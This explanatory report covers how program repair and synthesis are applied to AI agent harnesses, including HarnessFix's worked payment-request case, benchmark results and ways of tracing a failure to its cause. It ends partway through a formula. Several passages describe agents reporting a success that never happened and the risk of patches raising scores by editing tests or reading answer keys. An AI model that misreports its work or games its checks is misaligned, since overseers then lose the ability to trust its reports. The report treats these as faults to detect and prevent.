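# Repairing AI agents after failures with program synthesis and automated program repair

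## What are program repair and program synthesis, and what can they change in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. A shop's customer-service agent might look up an order, read the returns policy and issue a refund. A coding agent opens files, edits them and runs tests. When an agent fails, its developers can train the model further, or they can leave the model as it is and change the software around it. Researchers have begun to automate these software changes using methods from two older branches of computer science. Automated program repair finds and fixes faults in existing code, usually using tests to check the fixes. Program synthesis automatically produces a program from a statement of what it must do. Both were developed for ordinary programs, whose behaviour follows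 from their text. An agent's behaviour follows only partly from readable text, which limits what these methods can guarantee.

### What an agent consists of

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness includes all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the harness builds the prompt, processes the model's answer, calls external tools and tracks state at run time, repeating this cycle without a person steering each step.

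The word is new, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats its meaning as still settling. Authors draw the border in different places. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* includes the choice of model and its sampling settings. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) makes control mechanisms part of the definition, because without them an agent can report a success that never happened and nothing will catch it. For repair, the border that matters runs between what stays fixed and what may change. The base model stays fixed: nobody alters its weights, the numerical parameters it acquired in training. The rest is open to editing, and the inventory in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) and similar works comes to roughly this:

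- prompts and instruction files, the text that sets the model's role, rules and worked examples;
- tools and their descriptions, meaning the functions the model can call and the text from which it works out when to call them;
- context and memory code, which selects what the model sees of earlier steps and what survives from one session to the next;
- the control loop, with its turn limits, retries and handoffs to other agents;
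- checks, including tests that must pass before the agent may stop, and guards, which inspect a proposed action and can block it before it takes effect;
- permissions, which settle what files, networks and accounts the agent can reach.

A patch is a proposed change to any of these, whether one sentence of a prompt or a new Python function. It is based on a trace, which records the model messages, tool calls, results and errors from a single run in order.

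Developers have practical reasons to edit the harness first. Many can access their model only through a vendor's interface and cannot retrain it. An edited prompt or tool takes effect on the next run, a colleague can read the change line by line, and the team can restore the old version if the new one causes problems. Evidence also suggests that many failures originate in the harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews comparisons in which the same model ran inside different production harnesses. The most common failures (quitting before testing the work, looping on a failed command, overflowing the context window) were more closely related to the harness's design than to the model family, and the number of tokens used per solved task could differ tenfold.

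In their own experiment, Shah and Kathrotia placed a fixed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a bare 142-line harness and had it fix real bugs from two open-source Python projects. It solved 2 of 40 held-out tasks, which were not used to write or select harness patches. After an automated procedure had edited three of the harness's four modules, the same model solved 16. This was a small test of their own method, and the starting harness was so weak that most runs spent all 12 permitted turns re-reading large files, so the gain is little guide to how much a mature product would improve. The test does show that the harness alone can determine whether a capable model gets anything done. Under their framework, Shah and Kathrotia propose no harness edit when the tools worked, the model saw everything it needed and every retry still failed on the substance of the task, because the missing ability lies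 in the model.

### Repair as a loop around tests

The textbook definition of program repair is short. In the wording of Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair*, one starts from a buggy program *P* and a specification *S* that *P* fails to satisfy, and looks for a minimal transformation *P′* that does satisfy it. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough that one can check a candidate against it. Few programs come with one. In practice a test suite takes its place, and repair becomes a loop:

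1. Run the tests. At least one fails.
2. Locate the fault, that is, rank the parts of the code by how likely they are to be responsible.
3. Generate candidate patches at those places.
4. Run the tests again on each patched version.
5. Keep a patch that passes; otherwise return to step 3, or to step 2.

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced GenProg, the early landmark in program repair. It worked on existing C programs and needed no formal specification. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) gives a fuller account and follows one repair from start to finish. A small web server trusted the length that a request declared for itself, so an attacker could declare a negative length and overflow the server's memory. Le Goues and colleagues wrote two tests. The server failed the one that sends such a request and checks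 whether the server is still running, but passed the one that fetches the index page.

GenProg then recorded the lines that each test executed. The passing test executed lines 1–12 and 18 of the relevant function, and the failing test executed lines 1–11 and 13–18. GenProg therefore targeted lines 13–17, which only the failing test reached. At such places it deletes statements, swaps them, or inserts statements copied from elsewhere in the program, on the assumption that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it in another. It scores each variant by the tests it passes and creates new variants from the better ones. In this example, another function contained the missing length check, and the search eventually copied it in. GenProg then removed changes that the tests did not require. Across 16 programs, with 100 attempts on each, the search found a passing patch in 77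 per cent of attempts on average.

Without the index-page test, the search could accept a server that survives the attack by ignoring every request. Le Goues and colleagues show such a variant, which only the index-page test rejects.

That case explains the distinction between plausible and correct patches, which the whole field relies on. A plausible patch passes the available tests, while a correct patch does what the developers intended, even on untested inputs. A plausible patch that fails on further tests overfits. Plausible patches can far outnumber correct ones. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked GenProg's reported patches for 105 defects and found correct ones for two.

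Language models have since taken over writing patches. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sorts 66 such systems by what guides the repair: fine-tuning, the prompt, a workflow that a designer fixed in advance, or a model that chooses its next step as it goes. A system in which the model directs the repair is itself an agent, so agents can do the repairing as well as be repaired. Better patch-writing does not remove the dependence on tests. It does not settle step 2 either, because the place where a program crashes may not be where the mistake is, as *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) notes from experience at Oracle.

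### Synthesis from counterexamples

Program synthesis begins with the specification and has no broken program to mend. In the Sketch system, which Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, presented in 2006, a programmer writes a partial program with holes in it, plus a separate description of the intended behaviour, and the synthesizer fills the holes. The smallest example in Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, is the line y = x × ??, together with the requirement that y equal x + x. The synthesizer replaces the hole with 2. (Sketch programs also contain something called a "harness". There the word means the procedure that states the test, and it has nothing to do with agents.)

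Program synthesis is difficult because it must find a program *P* that satisfies the specification σ(*P*, *x*) for every input *x*. Trying every program on every input is infeasible. Solar-Lezama mentions sketches with up to 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and more than 2³⁰⁰ possible completions. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) splits the task between two components. A generator proposes a program that satisfies σ on a small set of inputs collected so far. A verifier then searches for any input on which the program violates σ. If no such input exists, the program is finished. Otherwise, the verifier's counterexample is added to the set and the generator tries again.

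The method is fast because a counterexample eliminates every program that would fail on the same input, not just the one being tested (Solar-Lezama, 2018, *Introduction to Program Synthesis*). For one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the synthesizer worked out more than 1,024 integer constants after looking at only 600 candidates.

A guard for the shop's agent is a small enough example to work through the loop by hand. The guard receives two facts about a proposed refund, the amount and whether the shop has already refunded the order. The specification is that the guard allows the refund if and only if the amount is at most 100 and the order has not yet been refunded. Suppose the generator starts with two known cases, both for orders that have not been refunded. The guard should allow a refund of 50 and block a refund of 150.

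The generator first proposes "allow if amount ≤ 100", the simplest program that fits both cases. The verifier looks for an order on which this candidate and the specification disagree, and finds an already refunded order with amount 40, which the candidate allows and the specification forbids. The generator now has three cases to satisfy, and no rule about the amount alone properly captures the new one, so it proposes "allow if amount ≤ 100 and the order has not been refunded". The verifier searches again and finds no disagreement, because the candidate and the specification are now the same condition. A solver (a program that decides whether any values can make a formula true) can establish this for all amounts without trying each one.

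If that verifier is replaced with tests on the same three orders (50 and not yet refunded, 150 and not yet refunded, 40 and already refunded), the second candidate passes. So does "allow if amount ≤ 120 and the order has not been refunded", which would pay out 110 against the rules. Adding tests at 100 and 101 exposes that mistake, but not a guard that is correct except that it also allows a refund of exactly 5,000. Only testing every possible order would rule out all such errors, so passing a shorter list guarantees correct behaviour only on the orders in it.

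*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) makes the same distinction in general terms. The CEGIS loop can run with a verifier that finds counterexamples but cannot prove that none remain, but only a sound verifier, whose approval amounts to a proof, can establish that the result is correct. Sketch's guarantee is stronger than passing a list of tests but weaker than a full proof, because it covers all inputs up to a chosen bound. Rare failures also make the search harder. Solar-Lezama's lecture notes give the requirement x ≠ y + ??, which no constant can satisfy for every x and y, although for any finite set of pairs some constant will. Each wrong candidate fails on so few inputs that a counterexample rules out almost no other candidates, and the loop keeps going.

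### Carrying the methods over to agents

Most of the vocabulary has a direct counterpart in an agent. This report also uses "evaluator" to mean the set of tests or the scoring program that determines whether a run succeeded.

| In ordinary software | In an agent |
|---|---|
| Program under repair | The harness, with the base model fixed |
| Bug report | Trace of a failed run |
| Source file | Prompt, tool code, tool description or workflow |
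| Fault localisation | Finding the decisive step in the trace and the part of the harness behind it |
| Test suite | Task set, with an evaluator |
| Regression test | A task the agent solved before the patch |
| Plausible patch | A patch that passes the available tasks |
| Specification | Success criteria for the task, plus rules on what the agent may do |
| Counterexample | A task or proposed action on which the revised agent goes wrong |

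*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) applies the last row literally to the repair of ordinary code repositories, where the search covers prompts, test fixtures and checks as well as code. Each counterexample includes an input, the rule that a repair must preserve, and a known bad repair that the acceptance check has to reject.

The analogy fails in three places, the first being that an agent's runs vary. GenProg could assume that a failing test would fail again, and the paper sets aside nondeterministic bugs because the method cannot always localise them. In agents, nondeterminism is normal. Suppose an agent solves a task in half its runs. If it fails once and someone applies a patch that changes nothing of consequence, the rerun still has a one-half chance of succeeding and making the patch look like a repair. Shah and Kathrotia note that diagnosis has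 the same problem, since a single failed run mixes random slips, such as a mistyped search pattern, with real defects of the harness. They therefore restate the goal as finding the harness *h* that maximises the expected success rate E[*R*] over tasks and runs, subject to a ceiling on average token cost and to a validation gate, the rule that decides from test results whether to adopt a patch. Whether *P′* satisfies *S* was a yes-or-no question, but an expected success rate can only be estimated, and each estimate requires running the agent.

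The second break is that natural-language instructions have no exact semantics. A verifier can reason about a line of Python because the language definition fixes its meaning, but the effect of a sentence in a prompt depends on the model and the context. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, one method could only add written rules, and the first rule it wrote forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 held-out tasks from the second project, the number of runs that ended that way rose from 3 to 6. With so few tasks the rise may well be chance, but the rule clearly did not prevent such endings. A competing version of the harness enforced the requirement in code, and the count was zero. When that harness was run with a stronger model, one run in 20 did end that way, because the code waives the check on the final turn. A reader can find that exception in the code, but can't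 tell from a written rule when the agent will break it.

Last, a full specification rarely exists, and writing one is hard even for sorting a list. Solar-Lezama's lecture notes go through several attempts. The first would accept [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] as the sorted form of [3, 2, 4, 2, 1], and few people would come up with the final, working version on their own. Chandramohan and colleagues had no specifications for the code they wanted to repair, so they asked a language model to write them. In some of their examples, the generated specification was wrong in the same way as the patch, and the tests caught neither error. The refund rule is also incomplete. It permits a refund of 100 on an order that cost 20, and a refund of −500, which is a charge to the customer. The solver would approve a guard that allows both, because the guard matches the formula. Proof-based acceptance of a patch is therefore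 realistic for narrow pieces of a harness such as this guard, which has two inputs and a rule that people can write down and debate. A task like "resolve the customer's complaint" has no such formula, so the evaluator has to rely on examples.

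## What does a full repair look like, from failed run to accepted patch?

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a system that reads an agent's failed runs and its harness, then produces a patched harness. Broadly, like GenProg, it finds the fault, writes a patch and tests it. Much more of the work comes before the patch, though, because a failed agent run doesn't point to a line of code the way a failed test does. Of the system's four language-model agents, one puts the traces into a common structure, one diagnoses the failures, one writes patches and one checks them.

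### A payment request that never went through

The paper's worked example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps by writing code that calls the apps' programming interfaces (APIs). The agent has to create a payment request for 54.0 with the description "Amazon Purchases". The run goes wrong over four steps, numbered S3 to S6:

- S3: The agent reads the documentation for the function `create_payment_request`, which lists `user_email` among the required fields.
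- S4: The agent calls the function with an amount and a description but leaves out the email address.
- S5: The call fails. The harness discards the error message and logs the call as a success, although the app's database contains no new payment request.
- S6: The agent calls `complete_task()`, and the harness accepts this as the end of the task.

The model made the first mistake, since it had just read that the field was required. But if the harness had passed the error message back, the agent could have added the address and tried again. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten pairs of runs. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task under different harnesses. The outcome usually depended more on whether the harness returned the failure as usable feedback than on whether the model could repair the error.

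### Structuring the trace

Agents log their runs in different formats, so HarnessFix first translates every trace into a common form, which Chen and colleagues call the Harness-aware Trace Intermediate Representation (HTIR). Each step has a number, the full message sent and the full message returned. The trace agent then annotates each step with its role (such as looking something up, calling a tool or submitting the result), its status (success, failure, timeout or blocked) and its effect, if any, on files or stored data. In the payment run, S5 already looks suspicious because its status is "success" but it had no observable effect.

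HTIR also connects the steps with two kinds of link, both borrowed from the analysis of ordinary programs. A data-flow link shows where the content of a message came from. In the example, one such link runs from the documentation in S3 to the call in S4 and includes the relevant passage from each, so a reader can see that `user_email` is listed as a required field but is missing from the call. A control-flow link shows why the harness moved from one step to the next. The link from S5 to S6 records that the harness let the agent finish because the last call had the status "success", without checking whether anything had changed.

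The two kinds of link catch different faults. A harness can assemble a message correctly but misinterpret the reply, or run its steps in the right order but drop information that a later step needs.

A compiler can work out such links from the text of an ordinary program, but HarnessFix has to use a language model to infer them. The trace agent searches back through earlier steps for passages that the later message copies or rephrases. The S3–S4 link involves rephrasing, so it depends on the model's judgement. The quoted passages let a reader check that link, but they don't guarantee that the model has found every link or that each one is real.

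A patch has to change a file, but a trace contains only events, so HTIR links the two with what Chen and colleagues call implementation anchors. Each anchor identifies a range of lines in a harness file (or a prompt, a tool description or a validator) and records how that part of the harness relates to the step, with evidence for the connection. For the S3–S4 link, the anchor identifies both the prompt template that tells the agent to use the apps' APIs and explains how to look up their documentation, and the Python function that fills it in when a run begins.

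Finally, the trace agent assigns each suspicious step to one or more of seven layers of the harness: the execution environment, the tool interface, context and memory, the lifecycle (the control loop, retries and stopping), observability (logs and error reports), verification, and governance (permissions and policies). It assigns S5 to observability because the harness hid the error, and S6 to lifecycle and verification because the harness accepted the task as complete without evidence.

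### From one failure to a recurring flaw

The diagnosis agent starts from the evaluator's verdict, in this case that the expected payment request doesn't exist. It follows the links backwards from the last step and collects every earlier step that could plausibly have contributed. It then checks, one step at a time, whether each created the problem, passed it on, hid it, or failed to stop it. In the payment run, S4 created the faulty call, S5 hid the error and S6 let the task end. The agent's diagnosis record lists the responsible steps, the root cause, the supporting evidence and the layers involved.

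To measure how accurate these diagnoses are, Chen and colleagues had three annotators label 80 failed test runs, 20 from each of four benchmarks. Diagnosis from raw traces identified the right step in 44 runs (55 per cent), and diagnosis with the full HTIR structure did so in 68 (85 per cent), a difference too large to put down to chance. However, the labelled runs were all harness failures, so the test doesn't measure how often HarnessFix would attribute a model's mistake to the harness. That error rate would be worth knowing, because an unnecessary patch adds code and risk without removing a fault.

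Before patching the harness, HarnessFix compares the records from many failed runs and merges those that involve overlapping layers if their causes and evidence point to the same flaw. The payment run contributes to a flaw record titled "completion accepted without artifact/state effect", which could also cover an agent that falsely reports sending a message. Merging helps avoid a problem that Shah and Kathrotia describe: systems that add a rule after each isolated failure end up with overly specific rules and sometimes guard against failures that never happened. It also gives some protection against random diagnostic errors, which are unlikely to recur in the same form, but not against an error that the diagnosis agent makes every time.

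### Limiting what the patch may change

The next decision is what kind of change to allow. Chen and colleagues based their options on a study of 30 open-source agents, which they used mainly to catalogue the repairs that developers make in practice. They examined about 57,780 development records and classed 45.3 per cent as harness-related. That share describes what developers spend their time on and isn't an estimate of how many agent failures come from the harness, because developers can record a problem in their own code far more easily than one inside a vendor's model.

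HarnessFix turns this catalogue into repair operators. Each operator specifies a type of change, such as "require verification before finishing", the part of the harness it may edit, and the effect it should have. The repair agent looks up the operators for the layers named in the flaw record, discards those that don't fit the root cause, and picks one as the main repair. It may keep others to support it. For the payment flaw, the agent selected three operators: require verification before completion, require evidence of an effect before completion, and log API errors and changes in stored data. The logging supports the other two by recording information for the completion checks to use.

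The agent then writes a repair specification that ties these operators to the harness at hand. In the example it has three parts:

| Part of the specification | Payment example |
|---|---|
| Target and scope | The flaw "completion accepted without artifact/state effect"; the lifecycle, verification and observability layers; the three operators |
| Edit constraints | Allowed: the file `appworld_agent/core.py` and the code that records execution results. Forbidden: task data and answer keys, validation and test labels, public APIs |
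| Required behaviour | Expose API errors. Require evidence of an effect, such as a payment request record, before `complete_task()` |

This is closer to a brief for a contractor than to a specification in the program synthesis sense. It covers where to work, what to leave alone and what the result should do, but no solver could check a patch against "require evidence of an effect", because the phrase doesn't define what counts as evidence for each task.

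The list of forbidden files blocks the easiest way to cheat, which is to raise the score by changing the tests or reading the answers. The specification also doesn't tell the agent to include `user_email`, which the model originally left out. Such a rule would have fixed this one call, whereas a visible error and a stricter check on completion can help with any API call that fails silently.

However, a broader repair can also break more tasks. Suppose the patched harness required a change in stored data before every `complete_task()` call. An agent asked only how much its user spent last month would have nothing to change and could never finish. The specification doesn't rule out this mistake, so the tests have to catch it.

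### Accepting or rejecting the patch

A candidate patch goes through two checks. The validation agent first compares the edited files with the specification and looks for syntax errors and other faults that static analysis can find. A patch that edits a forbidden file should fail this check. HarnessFix then runs the patched harness on a validation set of tasks, separate from the failed runs that prompted the repair. It accepts the patch only if the target flaw's frequency falls by the required amount and the number of newly failing tasks stays within a limit.

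The limit permits some regressions, so a patch that fixes several tasks and breaks one may pass. That makes sense if every task counts the same, but it would be a poor rule for a harness in which some tasks matter much more than others, such as not paying the same invoice twice.

Only validation tasks that the agent could already solve can reveal a regression, so the size of the validation set also matters. Terminal-Bench, the smallest of the four benchmarks, has 17 validation tasks. The starting harness solved 17.6 per cent of the test tasks. If the validation tasks were about as hard, it solved roughly three of them, and the regression check depends on those few tasks. By the same reasoning, the check on SWE-bench Verified depends on about 23 of 50 tasks.

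HarnessFix stores the outcome whether the patch is accepted or rejected. For a rejected patch, it records whether the patch broke its specification, failed to reduce the flaw or caused too many regressions. The repair agent can consult this record before proposing the same change again.

### Results on four benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested HarnessFix on AppWorld and three other benchmarks. GAIA contains research questions with short factual answers, some of which depend on attached files. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real issues in open-source Python projects, and in Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, they carry out tasks at a command line. For each benchmark, the researchers chose an existing harness to start from and randomly divided the sampled tasks into a training set, whose failures HarnessFix could study, a validation set and a held-out test set. The scores below are the percentage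 of test tasks completed, averaged over three runs. GPT-5 mini was the base model and also powered HarnessFix itself.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Training / validation / test tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | open-deep-research | 60 / 30 / 60 | 43.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-swe-agent | 100 / 50 / 100 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| AppWorld | simplified ReAct code agent | 90 / 45 / 90 | 36.7 | 43.0 |
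| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified | Terminus-2 | 34 / 17 / 34 | 17.6 | 26.5 |

The gain is about 11 tasks on GAIA, 12 on SWE-bench Verified, 6 on AppWorld and 3 on Terminal-Bench. If we treat the before and after scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 7 on AppWorld, both larger than the corresponding percentage-point gains. This somewhat overstates the error, because both versions attempted the same tasks and each score averages three runs, but neither result would be convincing alone.

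Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro. The score rose in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.9 to 18.4 points, with an average of 11.1. Every model faced the same test tasks, so the 20 results aren't independent, but luck alone seems unlikely to produce a gain every time. The gain didn't consistently rise or fall with the starting score. On GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini started lowest and gained most, while on AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started highest and gained most.

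Chen and colleagues also tested whether a repair made for one model suits another. They took the GAIA harness that they had repaired with GPT-5 mini and ran it with the other four models, changing only what each provider's API required. The test covers only one benchmark, and GAIA is a favourable one for transfer. According to an earlier version of the paper, HarnessFix's edits there repaired the connection to an image-reading service, added support for Excel spreadsheets and audio files, and stopped the run from crashing when the agent couldn't describe an attachment. Any model needs to be able to open a spreadsheet, so a harder test would use repairs that compensate for one model's habits, such as stopping too early.

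The edits on the other benchmarks are similarly practical. On Terminal-Bench, the new harness blocks commands such as `exit` and `shutdown` that would end the agent's session, and does not finish while the terminal still shows clear signs of failure. On SWE-bench Verified, it rejects `git add -A`, which can add unrelated files to the submitted fix. On AppWorld, it adds a final check through read-only API calls before `complete_task()`, similar to what the payment example needed. Few of these edits would surprise an experienced developer. HarnessFix's contribution is to find them from the traces and test them without a person reading hundreds of logs.

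A repair can suit the benchmark better than it suits ordinary use. For example, one edit to the Terminal-Bench harness instructs the agent to prefer the official tests in the `/tests` directory. This is useful wherever that directory exists, but the held-out tasks come from the same benchmark and follow the same conventions, so a higher score on them can't show whether the instruction would help in ordinary terminal use.

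### Which stages account for the gain?

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of HarnessFix one at a time (ablation). The earlier version of the paper reports the results as counts of solved test tasks. The last column gives the total solved across the four benchmarks, out of 284 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | GAIA | AppWorld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 45 | 6 | 26 | 33 | 110 |
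| Edits to prompts only | 48 | 6 | 30 | 34 | 118 |
| Free-form editing, no operators | 49 | 6 | 30 | 34 | 119 |
| Trace summaries in place of diagnosis | 50 | 7 | 31 | 34 | 122 |
| No check on the validation set | 53 | 8 | 33 | 35 | 129 |
| Full HarnessFix | 57 | 9 | 37 | 38 | 141 |

Restricting repairs to prompts removes about three quarters of the gain. That fits the list of edits, since a prompt can't make a harness open a file format it doesn't support or return an error its code throws away.

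Neither a good diagnosis nor a constrained repair achieved much without the other. The free-form version had the same diagnoses as the full system and more freedom to act on them, yet it solved only nine more tasks than the starting harness. Chen and colleagues attribute this to edits in core parts of the code that mixed the intended fix with loosely related changes and caused regressions elsewhere. The version with trace summaries had the constrained repair operators but no proper diagnosis, and it did about as well. The two versions differed by three tasks in 284, which is too small a difference to rank them.

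The version that adopted every patch without the validation check still gained 19 tasks, compared with 31 for the full system. So most candidate patches must have been helpful, or at least harmless, before any filtering. The check added the other 12 tasks. On AppWorld it accounted for three of the five tasks gained, and Chen and colleagues suggest that regressions arise easily there because the layers interact closely.

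### Comparisons, costs and what the score leaves out

The same earlier version compares HarnessFix with harnesses that people designed for each benchmark. HarnessFix beat the best of them on all four, by 57 tasks to 48 on SWE-bench Verified, 9 to 7 on Terminal-Bench, 37 to 35 on GAIA and 38 to 37 on AppWorld. On the last three, automated repair brought a fairly plain harness to about the level of the best hand-built one. That is useful if the alternative is weeks of an engineer's time, but it is weaker evidence that HarnessFix finds repairs that people miss.

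The gap was wider against other automated methods. On GAIA with GPT-5 mini, HarnessFix reached 61.7 per cent. GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reflecting on traces, reached 46.7 per cent. SCOPE, which adds guidelines to the prompt, reached 45.0, and ReCreate, which can also write tools and procedures, reached 52.8. The prompt-based methods, SCOPE and GEPA, used 26.9 million and 32.6 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), while ReCreate used 67.9 million. HarnessFix used about 57.6 million, calculated from the percentage differences in the paper, or roughly 25 million more than GEPA for a score 15 percentage points higher.

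Chen and colleagues ran all of these comparisons themselves, including those with GEPA and with Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites harness code. Researchers usually know how to use their own system better than a rival's, so an independent test might find a smaller gap. A test that started from a mature commercial harness would be especially informative, because that harness would already support spreadsheets.

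The token counts cover the one-time repair but not the cost of running the repaired agent, which recurs with every task. Extra checks and retries can raise both that cost and the score. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied three other systems that rewrite harnesses and found that giving the original harness the same larger computing budget matched, on average, 14 per cent of the gain on the tasks used for the search. The study didn't test HarnessFix, so its share could be higher or lower.

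Safety is a larger omission. The main score in every experiment is task completion, and the validation gate checks whether the patch reduces the target flaw and whether any tasks newly fail. Neither would detect a change in the agent's behavior that doesn't affect the outcome of the task. The payment repair could introduce such a change. Its specification requires the repair agent to record API errors and make them visible, and an error message may contain a password or an access token. A patch that copied these messages in full into the agent's logs would meet the specification, help the agent recover from the missing email address and very likely raise its AppWorld score, but it would also store the user's credentials in the logs, where they don't belong.

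## How is a failure traced to its cause, and how often is the diagnosis wrong?

A repair system that misidentifies the faulty part of the harness edits code that worked and leaves the fault in place. HarnessFix identified the right step in 85 per cent of its labelled runs, but it had access to the harness's source code, and all of those runs had failed because of the harness. Language models given only the log of a failed run identify the wrong step more often than the right one. Some researchers therefore test a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and running the agent again.

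### Why the visible error is often not the cause

Suppose a research agent is asked about 2019 but opens the 2018 edition of a report at step 4. It copies the right table and adds the figures correctly, but its total at step 12 is wrong because it used the wrong edition. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes this pattern as a cascade, in which one faulty step leads to symptoms in later steps. *Aegis* (2025) handles cascades by counting only the first unsuccessful subtask in a run as the failure, and it ignores slips that the agent corrects on its own. The 142 failed runs in its sample averaged about 26 turns, so a failure could have started at many points.

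Some mistakes are easier to trace than others. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that output in the wrong format often stops a run at once, while well-formed but wrong output can pass unnoticed from step to step. The same symptom can have different causes. In an example from *ProbeAgent* (2026), a file is missing at the end of a run. The agent may have finished its analysis but never exported the result, or it may have tried to write the file and failed. A check before finishing could remind the agent to export, but it wouldn't repair a broken write function.

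It also takes repeated runs to tell a random slip from a recurring flaw. Over ten more runs after a failure, an agent that mistypes a search pattern one time in 20 would probably fail at most once, while one whose shell tool always loses the working directory would fail all ten. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend grouping failures by the error the tests or compiler reported and looking for groups that recur across tasks.

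### Asking a model to read the log

The usual test of diagnosing failures from logs is Who&When, a dataset presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. Annotators marked the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. In the original tests of three ways to have a model find these, the highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

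Later methods are more accurate. *FALAT* (2026), which searches the dependencies between steps, reaches 46.0 per cent step accuracy on the shorter, automatically generated runs and 29.1 per cent on the longer, hand-crafted ones. Claude Sonnet 4 without the search reached 38.8 and 18.9 per cent. Even if an answer within five steps of the label counts as correct, accuracy on the longer runs rises only to 53.4 per cent.

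*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at diagnosing failures. On the longer runs, commercial models only modestly outperformed much smaller open ones.

Another approach classifies errors as well as locating them. *AgentDebug*, presented at ICML 2026, sorts errors into memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level operations, then identifies the root cause and gives the agent corrective feedback. On failed runs from household simulations, research questions and a simulated web shop, its step accuracy was 17 per cent higher than the strongest baseline's. The feedback raised task success by 26 per cent in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40 to about 50 per cent. The similarly named toolkit *AgentDebugX* repaired 13 of 73 failed GAIA tasks in one rerun, compared with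 four to six for three self-correction methods.

Part of the low accuracy comes from the benchmark's labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 found the labelled step 53 per cent of the time on the other 15 cases and 7 per cent of the time on the uncertain ones. In seven of the uncertain cases, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, each of which went wrong in its own way. In one run, the agents tried to reach a web page by scrolling and later through a calendar. During the second attempt, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one. Blaming only one of the two agents would be arbitrary, and repairing either might have helped.

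The prompt also affects accuracy. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs from 6 to 24 per cent just by numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance in it.

### Changing a step and running again

If a decisive error is a step whose correction would save the run, the direct test is to correct the suspected step and see whether the run succeeds. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, divides a log into attempts wherever the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes which step went wrong and writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction from the coordinating agent. DoVer then restores the saved state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue, repeating this three times for each correction.

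DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. Otherwise, it checks whether the agents carried out the correction. When they did in at least two reruns, the hypothesis is partially validated if the agents got measurably further than before and refuted if they didn't. The remaining cases are inconclusive. The results below come from Magentic-One, a multi-agent system running on GPT-4o.

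| Source of the failed runs | Corrections tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 234 | 49 | 16 | 46 | 123 |

According to one refuted hypothesis, a task failed because the browsing agent didn't find a data file. The agent had already opened that file. When told to open it in a rerun, the agent opened it again and the task still failed. Without the rerun, a developer might have wasted time improving file search.

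Over half the tests gave no clear answer, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. In one case, the browsing agent received a correction to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. After Ma and colleagues added a scroll-to-bottom tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases. DoVer could expose these gaps in the harness but couldn't fix them itself, because its corrections only changed messages.

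Reruns can also succeed by luck. If an agent normally solves a task a quarter of the time, it has about a 16 per cent chance of succeeding in at least two of three reruns, even without a repair. A fair control would restart from the same step with the original message. Ma and colleagues used two self-correction methods for comparison, and neither fixed any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. But both methods worked from the end of the failed run, so they are not that control.

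Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, apply the same idea to every step except the last. Their Causal Responsibility Score (CRS) for step *sᵢ* is:

CRS(*sᵢ*) = max over *k* = 1, …, *K* of **1**[ *V*( *y*( τ[*i* ← *sᵢ*′⁽ᵏ⁾] ), *x* ) = 1 ]

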